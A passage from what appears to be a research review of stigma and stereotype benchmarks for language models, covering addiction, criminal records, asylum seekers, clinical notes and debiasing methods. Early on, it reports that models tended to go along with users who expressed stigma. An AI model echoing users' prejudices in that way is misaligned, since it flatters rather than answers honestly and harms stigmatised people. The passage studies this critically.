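| expresses the stigma | 69.0% |
| supports someone else's stigma | 63.5% |
| has the stigmatised condition and expresses stigma against themselves | 25.0% |
| has the stigmatised condition and is the target | 12.8% |

The models tended to go along with whoever was asking. They openly challenged the stigma in about 15 per cent of replies to single users and 5 per cent of replies to groups. In group conversations that included a target of the stigma and a defender, 79.9 per cent of replies expressed stigma. The figure rose to 97.5 per cent when two more people who agreed with the stigma replaced them.

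The eight models almost never introduced stigma themselves. Across all of them, the classifier flagged only 11 replies to single-user controls and 3 to group controls. In the Meta audit, by contrast, even neutral templates led to negative text about an addict or a felon. But the two tests measure different things, since a control message comes from a user with a practical problem, while a template such as "The felon was known for" contains little besides the label.

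The researchers also tested whether their classifier was reacting to the conversation rather than the reply. They took 100 group conversations and replaced only the model's reply with one free of stigma. The share that the classifier marked as stigmatising fell from 98 per cent to zero. This is a stronger check than any in the published description of Meta's regard scores, but the replacement replies clearly contained no stigma, and borderline replies are harder to classify.

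*SDARE-Bench* reports consistently high rates for both the threatening cluster and the "awkward" cluster, which contains stigmas, such as autism, that people see as visible and disruptive but not dangerous. Poor replies are therefore not linked only to stigmas with a reputation for danger, and the ranking of stigmas depends on what the user asks the model to do.

Earlier work on open-ended replies to stigma mostly concerned mental health. Moore and colleagues (2025) gave models fixed descriptions of people, then asked multiple-choice questions about how dangerous the people seemed and how much distance to keep from them. Link and Phelan describe a similar experiment about former mental patients, with human respondents. Moore and colleagues also examined open-ended replies, and concluded that language models cannot safely replace mental health providers because they express stigma and respond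 inappropriately.

### Stereotypes in stories

Multiple-choice bias tests have become easy for leading models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a widely used test of whether a model avoids guessing from stereotypes. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models from 10 developers for short stories to find out whether stereotypes remain when models write freely. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were current when the study appeared in May 2026.

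Each prompt gives the main character one attribute, such as a low income, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. The model chooses everything else. The 79 attribute values and 36 situations make 2,844 stories for each model and language, or about 650,000 across 23 models and 10 languages. Three language models then read each story and recorded 19 of the character's attributes, including age, education, religion and immigration status.

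No single story in such a collection needs to be offensive. A poor immigrant is a perfectly ordinary character, and a stereotype appears only if a model makes its poor characters immigrants far more often than its other characters. Le Jeune and colleagues test for this in two steps:

1. For each pair of attributes, such as income and immigration status, they test whether the second depends on the first.
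2. Where it does, they look for specific combinations that occur more often than chance would explain, and keep those with a lift of at least 2.

Lift is a ratio:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Here a is the attribute in the prompt and b is one that the model added. In an invented example, a model makes 10 per cent of all its characters immigrants, but 21 per cent of its low-income characters. The lift from low income to immigrant is 0.21 / 0.10, or 2.1.

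This design avoids two statistical problems in the Meta audit. Each attribute value has the same number of stories, 360 per model across all ten languages, so no label's result depends on only ten completions. The researchers also correct for testing many combinations, which reduces the risk that a chance result is mistaken for a stereotype.

A group of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated each association from 1 to 5 for whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that users rank highly had slightly more harmful associations.

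### Immigrants in the StereoTales results

Le Jeune and colleagues' online association tables include a link from low income to immigrant. The link appeared in 6 of the 23 models, with a lift of 2.1. The researchers also found it in 9 of the 10 languages when they analysed each one separately. Its average harm rating was 4.0.

Here the prompt said the character was poor and the model made the character an immigrant, whereas a completion audit would start from the immigrant label. When the StereoTales prompt started from that label, the combined analysis of all languages found only one harmful association, with being single, and only in one model.

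"Immigrant" also turned up in many other kinds of story. In all ten languages, models portrayed Muslim characters and healthcare workers as immigrants more often than average, with lifts of 1.6 and 1.8 respectively. Both lifts are below the threshold of 2 used in the main analysis. The healthcare link shows that the models don't confine immigrants to poverty or low-status work, although the raters judged this link harmful as well.

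These results leave much of the original question open. The label "immigrant" covers both a surgeon with a work visa and a person waiting for an asylum decision. The 19 attributes do not include criminal record or addiction, either as labels in the prompt or as things the researchers looked for in the stories, so this analysis would not detect a model that often made its immigrant characters thieves.

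### How models rate the harm of stereotypes

Le Jeune and colleagues asked the same 23 models to rate the associations for harm. The models' average ratings correlated moderately with the human panel's, at about 0.6. On average, the models gave lower ratings than the panel to stereotypes about income, education, employment and immigration status, and higher ratings to stereotypes about gender. Every model wrote stories containing associations that it rated as harmful.

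The differences are small. On the five-point scale, the models rated the underrated attributes 0.13 to 0.31 points lower than the human panel did, and their ratings were about 0.11 points lower overall. The panel was British and about 90 per cent white, so another panel might disagree with the models on different subjects.

A small difference in ratings can still matter near a cut-off. If an auditor uses a language model to decide whether a story about an immigrant is harmful, a rating of 3.8 instead of 4.0 may remove the story from the count. The models' ratings were too low on some of the same attributes that produced the most harmful associations, including education, employment and income. Relying on these ratings could therefore hide the most common stereotypes.

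### Refugees in Germany

Few bias tests examine particular groups of refugees. In *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025) tested 23 language models on 270 marginalised groups, including refugees in Germany and Egypt. They define a refugee as anyone forced to flee by persecution, war or violence, whatever their legal status, so their category includes asylum seekers.

Their results for Germany come from masked models. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences, one with a toxic description of a person and one with a non-toxic description, and inserted the names of refugee groups. A model's bias score for a group is the share of pairs in which the model gives the toxic sentence the higher probability.

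Most models had higher scores for refugee groups than for Germans, especially for Arabs, Afghans, Syrians and Russians. Scores for Ukrainians were an exception and were sometimes lower than those for Germans. Elsafoury and Hartmann connect this with European attitudes to non-white refugees, and with less media coverage of deaths in Africa and the Middle East. Race can't be the whole explanation, because scores for Russians were also high, and the researchers also point to the politics of Russia's war.

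The templates place the group's name before "man", "woman" or "person", so the scores may reflect associations with Syrians or Ukrainians as nationalities, whether or not the person fled. The scores still show why a single score for "an asylum seeker" can mislead. A model may associate the phrase with the groups that appear most often in hostile news stories, and treat a Ukrainian asylum seeker quite differently from an Afghan one.

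In Egypt, the masked models' scores were high for both refugees and Egyptians. When text-generating models were prompted in Arabic, refugee groups had some of the highest rates of hurtful completions. These results are a closer match for the Meta audit than the German results are, because they come from completions of unfinished sentences.

### Displaced people in Ukraine

*WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) studied internally displaced people, who have had to leave their homes but remain in their own country. Unlike asylum seekers, they usually share citizenship with the people around them, so prejudice against them can't be explained simply as hostility to foreigners.

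The researchers collected 46 stereotypes about displaced people, such as that they constantly depend on assistance or damage rented housing. They wrote each one as a Ukrainian sentence and paired it with a counter-stereotype, which typically attributes the outcome to a person's circumstances. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences in each pair.

Raw probabilities would be unfair, because the counter-stereotypes are usually longer and a longer sentence is less probable. Makovska and colleagues therefore compare each sentence x with a neutral copy xₙ, in which "people" replaces the name of the group:

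δ(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

If naming displaced people raises the probability of the stereotype more than that of the counter-stereotype, or lowers it less, the result counts as a preference for the stereotype. A score of 50 per cent means no overall preference.

The test covered six open models. In Ukrainian, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) preferred the stereotype about displaced people in 73.9 per cent of cases, MamayLM (12 billion) in 72.3 per cent and Qwen3 in 68.1 per cent. Two others showed no clear preference, and Llama 3.1 preferred the counter-stereotype. In English, only Llama 3.1 clearly preferred the stereotypes, at 68.6 per cent. The English sentences are machine translations that nobody had yet reviewed, so differences between the languages may come partly from the translation.

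The same model can assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence and still avoid the stereotype when asked a direct question. The researchers also described two people, one of them displaced, and asked which had done something that matches a stereotype, without giving enough information to tell. When Gemma 3 had no option to say that it couldn't tell, it chose the stereotyped answer in less than half of the Ukrainian cases (41.9 per cent).

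Some of these claims resemble common complaints about asylum seekers, for example that they receive benefits they don't deserve. The result is therefore relevant to migration more broadly, but it can't replace a test about asylum seekers, who also face claims about illegal entry and false applications.

### Criminal records in hiring, housing and sentencing

There is little direct evidence about criminal records in real decisions. SocialStigmaQA comes closest because it includes a question about whether to hire a candidate with each of the 93 stigmas. But the published rates combine results for this question with those for 36 others, and results for a criminal record with those for other threatening stigmas, so there is no separate figure for hiring, housing or sentencing.

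Research on race in hiring is further along. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications each, in an audit based on a method economists use to test human employers. The one model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Models from 2024 or later did not show this gap, and the overall direction of the bias reversed. The paper attributes the change to differences in how developers trained the models after their initial training on text.

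This finding does not show that the same models treat applicants with a conviction fairly. Developers have had strong reasons to remove racial discrimination, which the law forbids in hiring, but the law often allows employers to consider a conviction. A model could give the same answer for a Black and a White applicant with identical records and still reject both because of an old, irrelevant offence.

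Shannon and colleagues estimate that felony convictions are far more common among African American men than among men in general. A model that penalised every conviction equally would therefore reject a larger share of Black men, even if names made no difference to its decisions.

### Insults, advice and stories

The clearest evidence on open insults comes from another part of the study by Elsafoury and Hartmann. They had models complete sentences such as "[identity] person worked as a", much like the prompts in the Meta audit, and counted completions that contained a word from a list of hurtful terms. With prompts about groups in the United Kingdom, the rates were:

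| Model | Completions with a hurtful word |
|---|---|
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.4% |
| Aya, 8 billion | 23.7% |
| Flan-T5 | 6.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.44% |

GPT-4's rate is about one sixtieth of BLOOM's, which was also in the Meta audit. Release date alone does not explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 came out two years after BLOOM and did almost as badly. Training to follow instructions does not explain it alone either, because Aya had received that training. The prompts named groups defined by gender, sexuality, disability, ethnicity and religion, so the rates for felons and addicts could differ. A word list also misses accusations made in polite language.

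Unfavourable advice remains common in open models, at least when they must answer yes or no or when the user already holds the stigma. All the tests of advice about stigmatised people described above used open models, many of them small, so they don't show what advice an employer would now get from the leading closed models about a candidate with a felony conviction or a past addiction.

The evidence on stereotyped stories does include leading closed models, and the problem persists in all of them. Of the three labels, this evidence is relevant only to asylum seekers, and only indirectly, because it covers the much broader category of immigrants.

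## Does changing the wording or the instructions change the result?

Describing the same person in different words can change how people judge them, but the measured effects are narrower than the debate over language suggests. Wording also affects language models. Nine recent models recommended less intensive care when a patient's notes contained stigmatising language. Instructions and other corrections can make a model's text less negative overall, but in the Meta audit, labels for addiction and crime stayed at the top of GPT-2's ranking after these corrections.

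### Experiments on people

Much of the debate concerns person-first wording, such as "a person with a substance use disorder" instead of "an addict". *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?* (Kelly and Westerhoff, 2010) tested a similar change on 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences. Each clinician read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of a character, who either was "a substance abuser" or had "a substance use disorder". They then rated statements on three scales: whether the character was to blame and deserved punishment, whether the character was a threat to society, and whether the character was a victim who needed treatment.

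Only the first scale showed a difference. Clinicians who read "substance abuser" agreed more that the character was personally at fault and that punitive measures were appropriate. Even if wording had no effect, three independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 14 per cent of the time, so this result alone is modest evidence. The lack of a difference on the treatment scale is also weak evidence, because answers to that scale's questions were less consistent with one another than answers on the other two scales.

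One description uses a noun for the person and refers to "abuse", while the other uses a phrase and refers to a "disorder", so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

The comparison is cleaner for criminal records. In April 2016 the US Department of Justice began promoting phrases such as "person with a felony conviction" over "felon" and "offender". Denver, Pickett and Bushway (2017), in *The Language of Stigmatization and the Mark of Violence*, tested the idea behind this policy on a nationally representative sample of 996 American adults. Some read about "convicted criminals" and others about "people convicted of crimes". Reading "convicted criminals" made respondents think that people with violent convictions were more likely to reoffend. An earlier conference summary, *The Language of Stigma and the Mark of Violence* (Denver, Pickett and Bushway, 2016), states that the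 wording made a difference only for violent convictions.

In a second experiment, 1,540 people were asked whether to deny a hypothetical applicant a job. The experiment varied the job, the crime and the time since the conviction, but not the label. Respondents who expected reoffending were more willing to refuse the applicant, so a label that raises the perceived risk might lead to more refusals. Neither experiment tested both steps together, from label to perceived risk and from perceived risk to refusal.

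*"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"* (Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes, 2013) reports a survey experiment that varied both the label for migrants and the description of policies that would give them legal status. Replacing "illegal" with "undocumented" had little effect on support for these policies, except among first- and second-generation immigrants, who were more supportive when the word was "illegal". Changing a few words in the policy description had a fairly strong effect.

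Longer exposure to a wording may matter more than one survey question. Many newspapers reprint Associated Press stories, and Djourelova (2023) found that the agency's ban on the phrase "illegal immigrant" reduced support for several restrictive immigration policies. Both studies measured opinions about policy, however, and neither concerned the label "asylum seeker".

### Why a noun may suggest a fixed nature

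A noun such as "felon" places someone in a category, and people tend to assume that members of a category share an underlying nature, a tendency psychologists call essentialism. In an experiment by Gelman and Heyman (1999), some children heard that a girl called Rose was "a carrot eater", and others that she ate carrots whenever she could. Those who heard the noun were more likely to see carrot eating as a lasting part of who Rose was.

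"A person with a felony conviction" presents the conviction as one fact among others about somebody. It also refers to a past event, whereas "felon" seems to describe what the person is now. That may explain why crime-first wording raised expectations of future crime in Denver and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't explain why the effect was limited to violence.

A language model could reproduce the difference without any belief about human nature. The phrase "a person with a felony conviction" probably appears mostly in writing by advocates, researchers and officials who want to avoid stigma, and they often go on to discuss jobs, housing or voting rights. A prompt with that phrase may lead to milder completions because it resembles their writing.

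In the Meta audit, most of the largest BLOOM model's completions for "with a criminal background" were negative, even though this wording names the person first, as in "a woman with a criminal background". Standalone nouns such as "a felon" had too few completions for a fair comparison.

### Preferences among the people described

The people careful wording is meant to help don't all prefer the same words. The Recovery Research Institute's *People in treatment may prefer medically accurate, person-first language* summarises a survey of 450 people in treatment for substance use. When asked what counsellors should call their problem, they gave the highest average ratings to "addiction", "substance use" and "substance abuse", and some of the lowest to "substance misuse" and "substance-related disorder".

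Official US guidance is that clinicians should avoid the word "abuse", so a model that followed it would avoid one of the terms these patients liked best. The survey covered only people in treatment, and those who stay away from it because of stigma may have different preferences.

Another objection is that a new term can acquire the stigma of the old one. *What Does Addiction Mean To Me* traces the changes in official vocabulary. The first American diagnostic manual, in 1952, listed "drug addiction" under sociopathic personality. The World Health Organization moved from "addiction" to "dependence" in the 1950s, and the American manual followed in 1980, with "abuse" as a second category. The 2013 edition changed the formal labels to "substance use disorders". *Stigmatizing Substance Use Terminology in Grant Abstracts Following High-Level Language Guidance* (Eschliman, Kokaze and colleagues,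 2025) describes this change as part of an effort to recast the language of substance use.

"Abuse" has gone from an official diagnosis to a word that clinicians should avoid. This history fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because the definitions of the diagnoses changed along with their names. Even if "substance use disorder" eventually sounds as harsh as "abuse" does now, patients may benefit from it in the meantime.

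Person-first wording also still mentions the stigmatised fact. Jackl (2023) found that "returning citizen" led to more public support for policies to help former prisoners than "person who was formerly incarcerated". But "returning citizen" is vaguer, and some readers may not know what it means. An employer who already knows about a conviction can avoid both problems by writing "the applicant".

### Stigmatising terms in answers about alcohol and drugs

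Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models 60 clinical questions and checked the answers for stigmatising terms. De Vries and Schaub (2026) report in *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* that the models often used words such as "addict" and "alcoholic", especially when the user had already used such words.

Wang and colleagues then added guidelines from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse to the prompts. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* that this reduced stigmatising language by almost 30 per cent, but they don't specify whether the fall was proportional or in percentage points. If 35 of every 100 answers contained such a term at first, a proportional fall of 30 per cent would leave about 25, while a fall of 30 percentage points would leave 5.

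De Vries and Schaub stress that the models remained inconsistent and highly sensitive to wording. They also describe work by Hackl, who found that models often use person-first wording for depression and anxiety but do so far less reliably for addiction, and sometimes introduce stigmatising terms that the user had not used. Introducing such a term is stronger evidence of a problem than repeating the user's word.

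Counting stigmatising terms measures a model's vocabulary, not how it portrays the person. A count would flag "He was an addict for ten years and now runs the clinic" but miss "A person with a substance use disorder can't be trusted with money". A model could follow the language guidelines perfectly and still advise people to keep their distance from the person. Moore and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for this.

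Vocabulary can still affect readers. De Vries and Schaub report experiments by Mittal and colleagues in which people read AI-generated text about opioid use disorder. Stigmatising text made them more punitive and less supportive of treatment, while text written to reduce stigma led to more compassionate responses.

### Medical notes with stigmatising language

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording changes a model's decisions as well as its vocabulary. Goddu and colleagues (2018) had shown in an experiment that physicians treat a patient less aggressively after reading a stigmatising note. Huang and colleagues gave similar notes to nine models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1.

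Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with stigmatising ones of three kinds:

- doubt, as when a patient "claims" or "insists" that he is in pain;
- blame, as when he "refused" or "failed to" follow advice;
- maligning, as when the note calls him "narcotic dependent".

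Each condition had 15 versions of the note, from neutral to fully stigmatising. The researchers combined each version with 128 variations in the patient's name, age and other demographic details, which gave 1,920 prompts per model and condition. The model chose one of four treatments. The least intensive scored 0, the two intermediate ones each scored 50, and the most comprehensive scored 100.

The measure of bias is the change in the average score from the neutral note. Suppose a model chooses the most comprehensive treatment for 60 per cent of the neutral prompts and an intermediate one for the rest, for an average score of 80. If stigmatising language makes it choose the most comprehensive treatment for only 40 per cent, and an intermediate one for the rest, the average falls by 10 points to 70.

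All nine models recommended less intensive care when stigmatising sentences were added. A single sentence produced a significant change, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Sentences expressing doubt reduced treatment most. Fibromyalgia, which has no objective laboratory marker, was the most affected condition. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their recommendations most, and GLM-5.0 changed least.

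The models also filled in a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes, covering respect, empathy and whether the patient was likely to exaggerate. Ratings became more negative for every model and condition. Blame had the largest effect on the ratings, and the sickle cell patient's ratings fell most, although his treatment changed least. A model can therefore recommend much the same care while rating the patient considerably worse.

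Huang and colleagues compared these effects with those of patient demographics. For treatment choices they used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect association. For attitudes they used η², the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for. On both measures, their charts show far larger effects for stigmatising language than for name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation.

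The comparison is somewhat uneven because a fully stigmatising note differs from the neutral one in 21 places, while changing the patient's race may alter only one word. The result still suggests that a model can pass a test that swaps demographic details but fail one that changes how the note describes the patient.

The notes also differ in content, not just tone, although vital signs and laboratory results stay the same. The neutral sickle cell note explains that the patient missed an appointment because the journey by wheelchair was difficult. The stigmatising version replaces this explanation with "no-showed" and adds that he has been swearing at a nurse. Some of the effect may come from these differences in content. The scoring is also limited because it gives 100 points to the strongest opioid dose on offer for this patient, and more intensive care is not always better.

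Two of the notes include language about addiction. In the cirrhosis note, "alcohol use disorder" becomes "alcohol abuse", and in the sickle cell note, the patient is described as "narcotic dependent". These are two of many changes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an addiction label.

Hospital records give reason for caution about how much one word matters. In *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes*, Bradford, Bratches and colleagues (2024) examined 221 hospital stays and found stigmatising language in the notes for 64. The word was "abuse", which still appears in the official diagnostic codes, in 63 of the 66 instances. After adjusting for other factors, they found no significant link between this language and starting addiction medication, leaving against medical advice or returning within 30 days.

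On this evidence, replacing "abuse" with "use" might make a note more polite without changing the patient's care, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial effect. For readmission, the odds ratio was 0.77 with an interval from 0.23 to 2.35, which is compatible with odds anywhere from about a quarter as high to more than twice as high.

### Reasoning and rewriting as remedies

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had shown the largest treatment bias for each condition. The first was to raise the model's reasoning setting so that it worked through the case at greater length before choosing. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and it helped much less when the note contained a lot of stigmatising language.

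The second remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then base its decision on the rewritten version. The instructions defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than extra reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude ratings much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models are poor at recognising stigmatising language even though it influences them, but the study's design allows another interpretation. A model that isn't allowed to add anything can change "no-showed" to "did not attend", but it can't restore the missing explanation about the wheelchair journey, so the rewritten note would be polite but still make the patient look unreliable.

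Models can learn to recognise at least the more obvious stigmatising terms. Sethi and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model to flag stigmatising language about addiction in intensive care notes, and it was right 97.2 per cent of the time. Many of the notes contained stock phrases such as "alcohol abuse", which are easier to spot than a word like "insists", which implies doubt about the patient's account. Context made the task harder, since "junky" is an insult when it describes a patient but not when it describes a cough. On notes that all contained a suspect term, the trained model scored 0.90 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A model given only guidelines in its prompt scored 0.69.

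### Earlier attempts to correct GPT-2 and BlenderBot 3

In the Meta audit, Esiobu and colleagues tested corrections on much older models, in a setting closer to the original question. One correction was prompting, which began with a few handwritten instructions to avoid bias and toxicity. Another model revised the instructions over ten rounds, and the researchers kept the five best each time. They compared the resulting prompts with self-debiasing and adversarial triggering.

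On average, self-debiasing reduced negative output from the largest GPT-2 by 46 per cent, and prompting reduced it by 28 per cent in the largest BlenderBot 3. These averages give equal weight to the percentage reduction on each of six datasets, including BOLD, where toxic text was already rare and fell from 0.35 to 0.10 per cent. On HolisticBiasR, the dataset with labels for addiction and crime, self-debiasing reduced GPT-2's negative output by only 25 per cent.

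The table shows the HolisticBiasR results. It omits self-debiasing for BlenderBot 3, which the researchers tested on a much smaller sample.

| Model and method | Negative rate | BiasScore | Top descriptor | Its interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no correction | 18.5% | 66.8 | an addict | 50 to 100% |
| GPT-2, prompting | 18.4% | 69.0 | drug addicted | 57.2 to 69.1% |
| GPT-2, self-debiasing | 13.9% | 64.0 | a felon | 40 to 100% |
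| GPT-2, adversarial triggering | 20.1% | 61.1 | a drug addict | 50 to 100% |
| BlenderBot 3, no correction | 29.7% | 79.2 | a Jew | 60 to 100% |
| BlenderBot 3, prompting | 19.5% | 72.1 | a conspiracy theorist | 40 to 100% |

GPT-2's top descriptor concerned addiction or crime under every method. The changes from "an addict" to "a felon" or "a drug addict" mean little, because each of these labels had only about ten completions. The result for "drug addicted" is much more precise. Its interval is consistent with about 202 negative completions out of 320 (63 per cent), even though the prompt told the model to avoid bias.

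With self-debiasing, about 22 fewer of the 774 descriptors counted as signs of bias, which lowered GPT-2's BiasScore by less than three points. The score fell much further on BOLD, from 72 to 44. But only about 24 of the roughly 23,700 BOLD completions were still toxic after self-debiasing. Many of the 25 groups probably had no toxic completions and passed automatically.

Crowd workers also checked for stereotypes and found them in 23 per cent of GPT-2's completions both before and after self-debiasing, although the method had clearly reduced negative regard in a separate set of completions. A correction that suppresses hostile words may leave politely worded stereotypes in place.

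### How the average can fall while the ranking stays the same

A correction that reduces every group's negative rate by the same proportion can't change how the groups rank. Suppose the rate is 60 per cent for "an addict" and 10 per cent for "a librarian", and the background rate is 20 per cent. If the correction removes a quarter of the negative completions for every label, the three figures become 45, 7.5 and 15 per cent. The addict's rate is still three times the background rate.

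The BiasScore also stays about the same, because it compares each group with a background rate that has fallen along with the others. The correction has still helped, since 15 fewer of every 100 completions about an addict are negative. A ranking or a BiasScore on its own would not show this improvement.

The benefit can also go entirely to groups that already had low rates of negative text. Suppose ten labels have equal samples, and the rate is 10 per cent for nine of them and 60 per cent for "an addict", giving an average of 15 per cent. If the rate for the nine falls to 5 per cent and the rate for "an addict" doesn't change, the average drops to 10.5 per cent. Negative text has fallen by 30 per cent overall, but the rate for "an addict" has gone from 4 times the average to 5.7 times.

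The BiasScore can improve while a model's text gets worse. This happened with GPT-2 when adversarial triggering raised the model's background rate, which made the threshold more lenient.

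## When does a negative completion wrong the people described?

A negative completion wrongs people when it expresses contempt for them or gives them faults that their label does not imply. Restating what the label means usually wrongs nobody. The Meta audit counted both as negative, so its rates alone can't show how unfairly a model treats felons, addicts or asylum seekers. People also disagree about what fairness requires. Some hold that every group should have the same negative rate, others that each group is owed a minimum of respect, and others that labels for conduct deserve less protection than labels for identity.

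### Four kinds of negative completion

The table sorts invented remarks that a model might add after writing that someone "worked as a cook".

| Kind | A felon | An addict | An asylum seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed content | "he had a conviction for a serious crime" | "he found it hard to stop taking drugs" | "he was waiting for a decision on his claim" |
| True but needless generalisation | "many people who leave prison go back" | "people who give up drugs often relapse" | "many asylum claims fail" |
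| False stereotype | "felons always steal if they get the chance" | "addicts lie to everyone" | "asylum seekers make up their stories" |
| Contempt | "he was scum" | "he was a waste of a hospital bed" | "he was a parasite" |

Entailed content about an asylum seeker contains nothing discreditable, so a careful reader would not mark it as negative at all.

A generalisation is needless when it is true of many people in the group but irrelevant to the subject. For example, relapse rates are relevant when a doctor explains how long to continue treatment, but in a sentence about a cook with a history of addiction, they only lead the reader to expect him to relapse.

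Evidence can refute a false stereotype. For example, one honest addict disproves the claim that addicts lie to everyone. Contempt can't be refuted in the same way, because calling a man a waste of a hospital bed denies that his life matters as much as other people's without making any factual claim about what he did.

Many completions in an audit are harder to sort because they describe one invented person. "The asylum seeker was known for picking pockets" is not false, since this asylum seeker doesn't exist, and it makes no claim about any other. The problem appears only in the whole set of completions. If a model described 60 of 100 invented asylum seekers as thieves, the set would give a false picture of asylum seekers.

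A completion that only an auditor reads hurts nobody. It matters as evidence of what the model will write for other people, and the developers who release the model and the people who use it are responsible for that text.

### Three hard cases

Americans may still call a 60-year-old man a felon for a burglary he committed at 19, but the word entails only the old conviction. "The felon had once broken into a house" is a plausible guess at what the conviction was for, while "the felon was dangerous" is a claim about his present character that the label doesn't support. Who introduced the label also matters. If a user mentions a neighbour's conviction from the 1980s and the model replies with advice about "the felon", the model has introduced a label that defines the neighbour by one event in his past.

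"Addict" is ambiguous for someone in recovery. Members of some recovery groups call themselves addicts for life, whereas a doctor might describe the same person's disorder as in remission. "The addict could not stop using heroin" restates the label if "addict" has its ordinary sense of someone who is currently addicted, but it misdescribes a person who stopped eight years ago. A bare template gives no hint of recovery, so the ordinary sense is the fairer assumption. If the prompt mentions eight years of recovery and most completions still describe the person as using heroin, the prompt no longer implies those completions.

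A completion that links an asylum seeker to a crime looks simpler to judge, because the label implies no crime. "The asylum seeker was arrested for stabbing a man" could accurately continue a news report about a real arrest. After a neutral template, it is a made-up accusation, and a stereotype if such accusations recur.

It is less clear whether a completion wrongs asylum seekers by mentioning illegal entry, since many do cross a border without permission. But the 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states to punish refugees for illegal entry if they come directly from danger, report promptly to the authorities and show good cause. A completion that treats the crossing as proof of a criminal character applies a false stereotype.

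### The case for equal negative rates

The argument for equality has three steps:

1. The template is the same for every label, so it gives no reason to describe one person worse than another.
2. Belonging to a group is no reason either.
3. A gap between two groups' negative rates is therefore unjustified, and a fair model would have none.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat differences between groups as unfair. They attribute this partly to convenience, because an auditor only has to swap the name of the group and check whether the output changes. Requiring equal treatment also has a moral advantage, because auditors who decide which groups deserve worse text may excuse their own prejudices.

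Belonging to a group can be a reason for a worse description, since the word "felon" gives information about what someone did. To reach equal rates of negative completions for felons and librarians, a model would have to avoid mentioning convictions or invent misdeeds for librarians. A model whose completions are negative 60 per cent of the time for addicts and 10 per cent of the time for librarians could also close the gap by insulting more librarians, which would not help addicts.

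Supporters of equality can repair the argument by demanding equal rates only for negative content that a label doesn't entail. This version is much harder to reject, because a felon's conviction explains why a text might mention crime but gives no more reason for an insult than a librarian's job does.

Even then, equal counts may not mean equal harm. In one of their tests, Wang and colleagues treat a false assumption as more harmful when it matches a stereotype, so that taking a Muslim for a terrorist is worse than taking an atheist for one. By the same reasoning, ten accusations of fraud against asylum seekers do more harm than ten against librarians, because they reinforce a suspicion that many readers already have. A model that accuses both groups at the same rate could therefore still be unfair to asylum seekers.

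### The case for a minimum of respect

Esiobu and colleagues reject strict equality as the goal and want models to "sufficiently respect all subgroups". The argument for such a threshold is that fairness should protect people from bad treatment. A group that a model describes decently has no serious complaint if the model describes another group even better, so it is enough to keep every group above an acceptable level. On this view, a model could never become fairer by insulting a better-treated group, such as librarians, more often.

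In their ethics statement, they doubt that treating all users identically is the best aim. A model might, for instance, need to take extra care with certain topics to avoid repeating painful stereotypes about a marginalised community. They also warn that a set of metrics can appear to cover every possible harm.

The audit's measure doesn't fit this idea well, because it sets the acceptable level at the model's own average. For any single group, that standard is looser than equality, since the group's rate can also be below the average. But all the groups can meet it only if their rates are equal, because if one group's rate is below the average, another's must be above it.

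Even a model that achieved this would score badly on the published BiasScore, which also counts inconclusive results as signs of bias. If all 774 descriptors had a true rate of negative completions of 18.5 per cent, the audit's sample sizes would still put the upper end of the interval above the average for nearly all of them. The model would score about 96, worse than any model in the audit.

A fixed limit would express the idea better. An auditor might require, for example, that no more than one in 1,000 completions about any group contain contempt, regardless of how the model describes other groups. Someone still has to choose the number, and a group just inside the limit could receive ten times as many insults as another. Supporters of a threshold accept such a gap if both rates are very low, while supporters of equality consider it unjust.

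### The case for treating conduct differently

Many people would object that an audit should not treat negative text about felons and addicts like negative text about Mexicans or women. They would argue that it is fair to judge people for what they choose to do, but not for their ancestry or sex. On this view, felons and addicts acquired their labels through their own choices, so negative text about them may be fair criticism.

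Research on attribution, the way people explain the causes of behaviour, shows why this argument appeals to so many. In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Weiner and colleagues compared reactions to ten stigmas, including drug addiction. People saw the onset of physical stigmas as beyond the person's control, so they felt pity and were willing to help. They saw mental and behavioural stigmas as controllable, and felt more anger and were less willing to help. Yeung and Feldman repeated one of the two original experiments with 804 Americans and found the same pattern.

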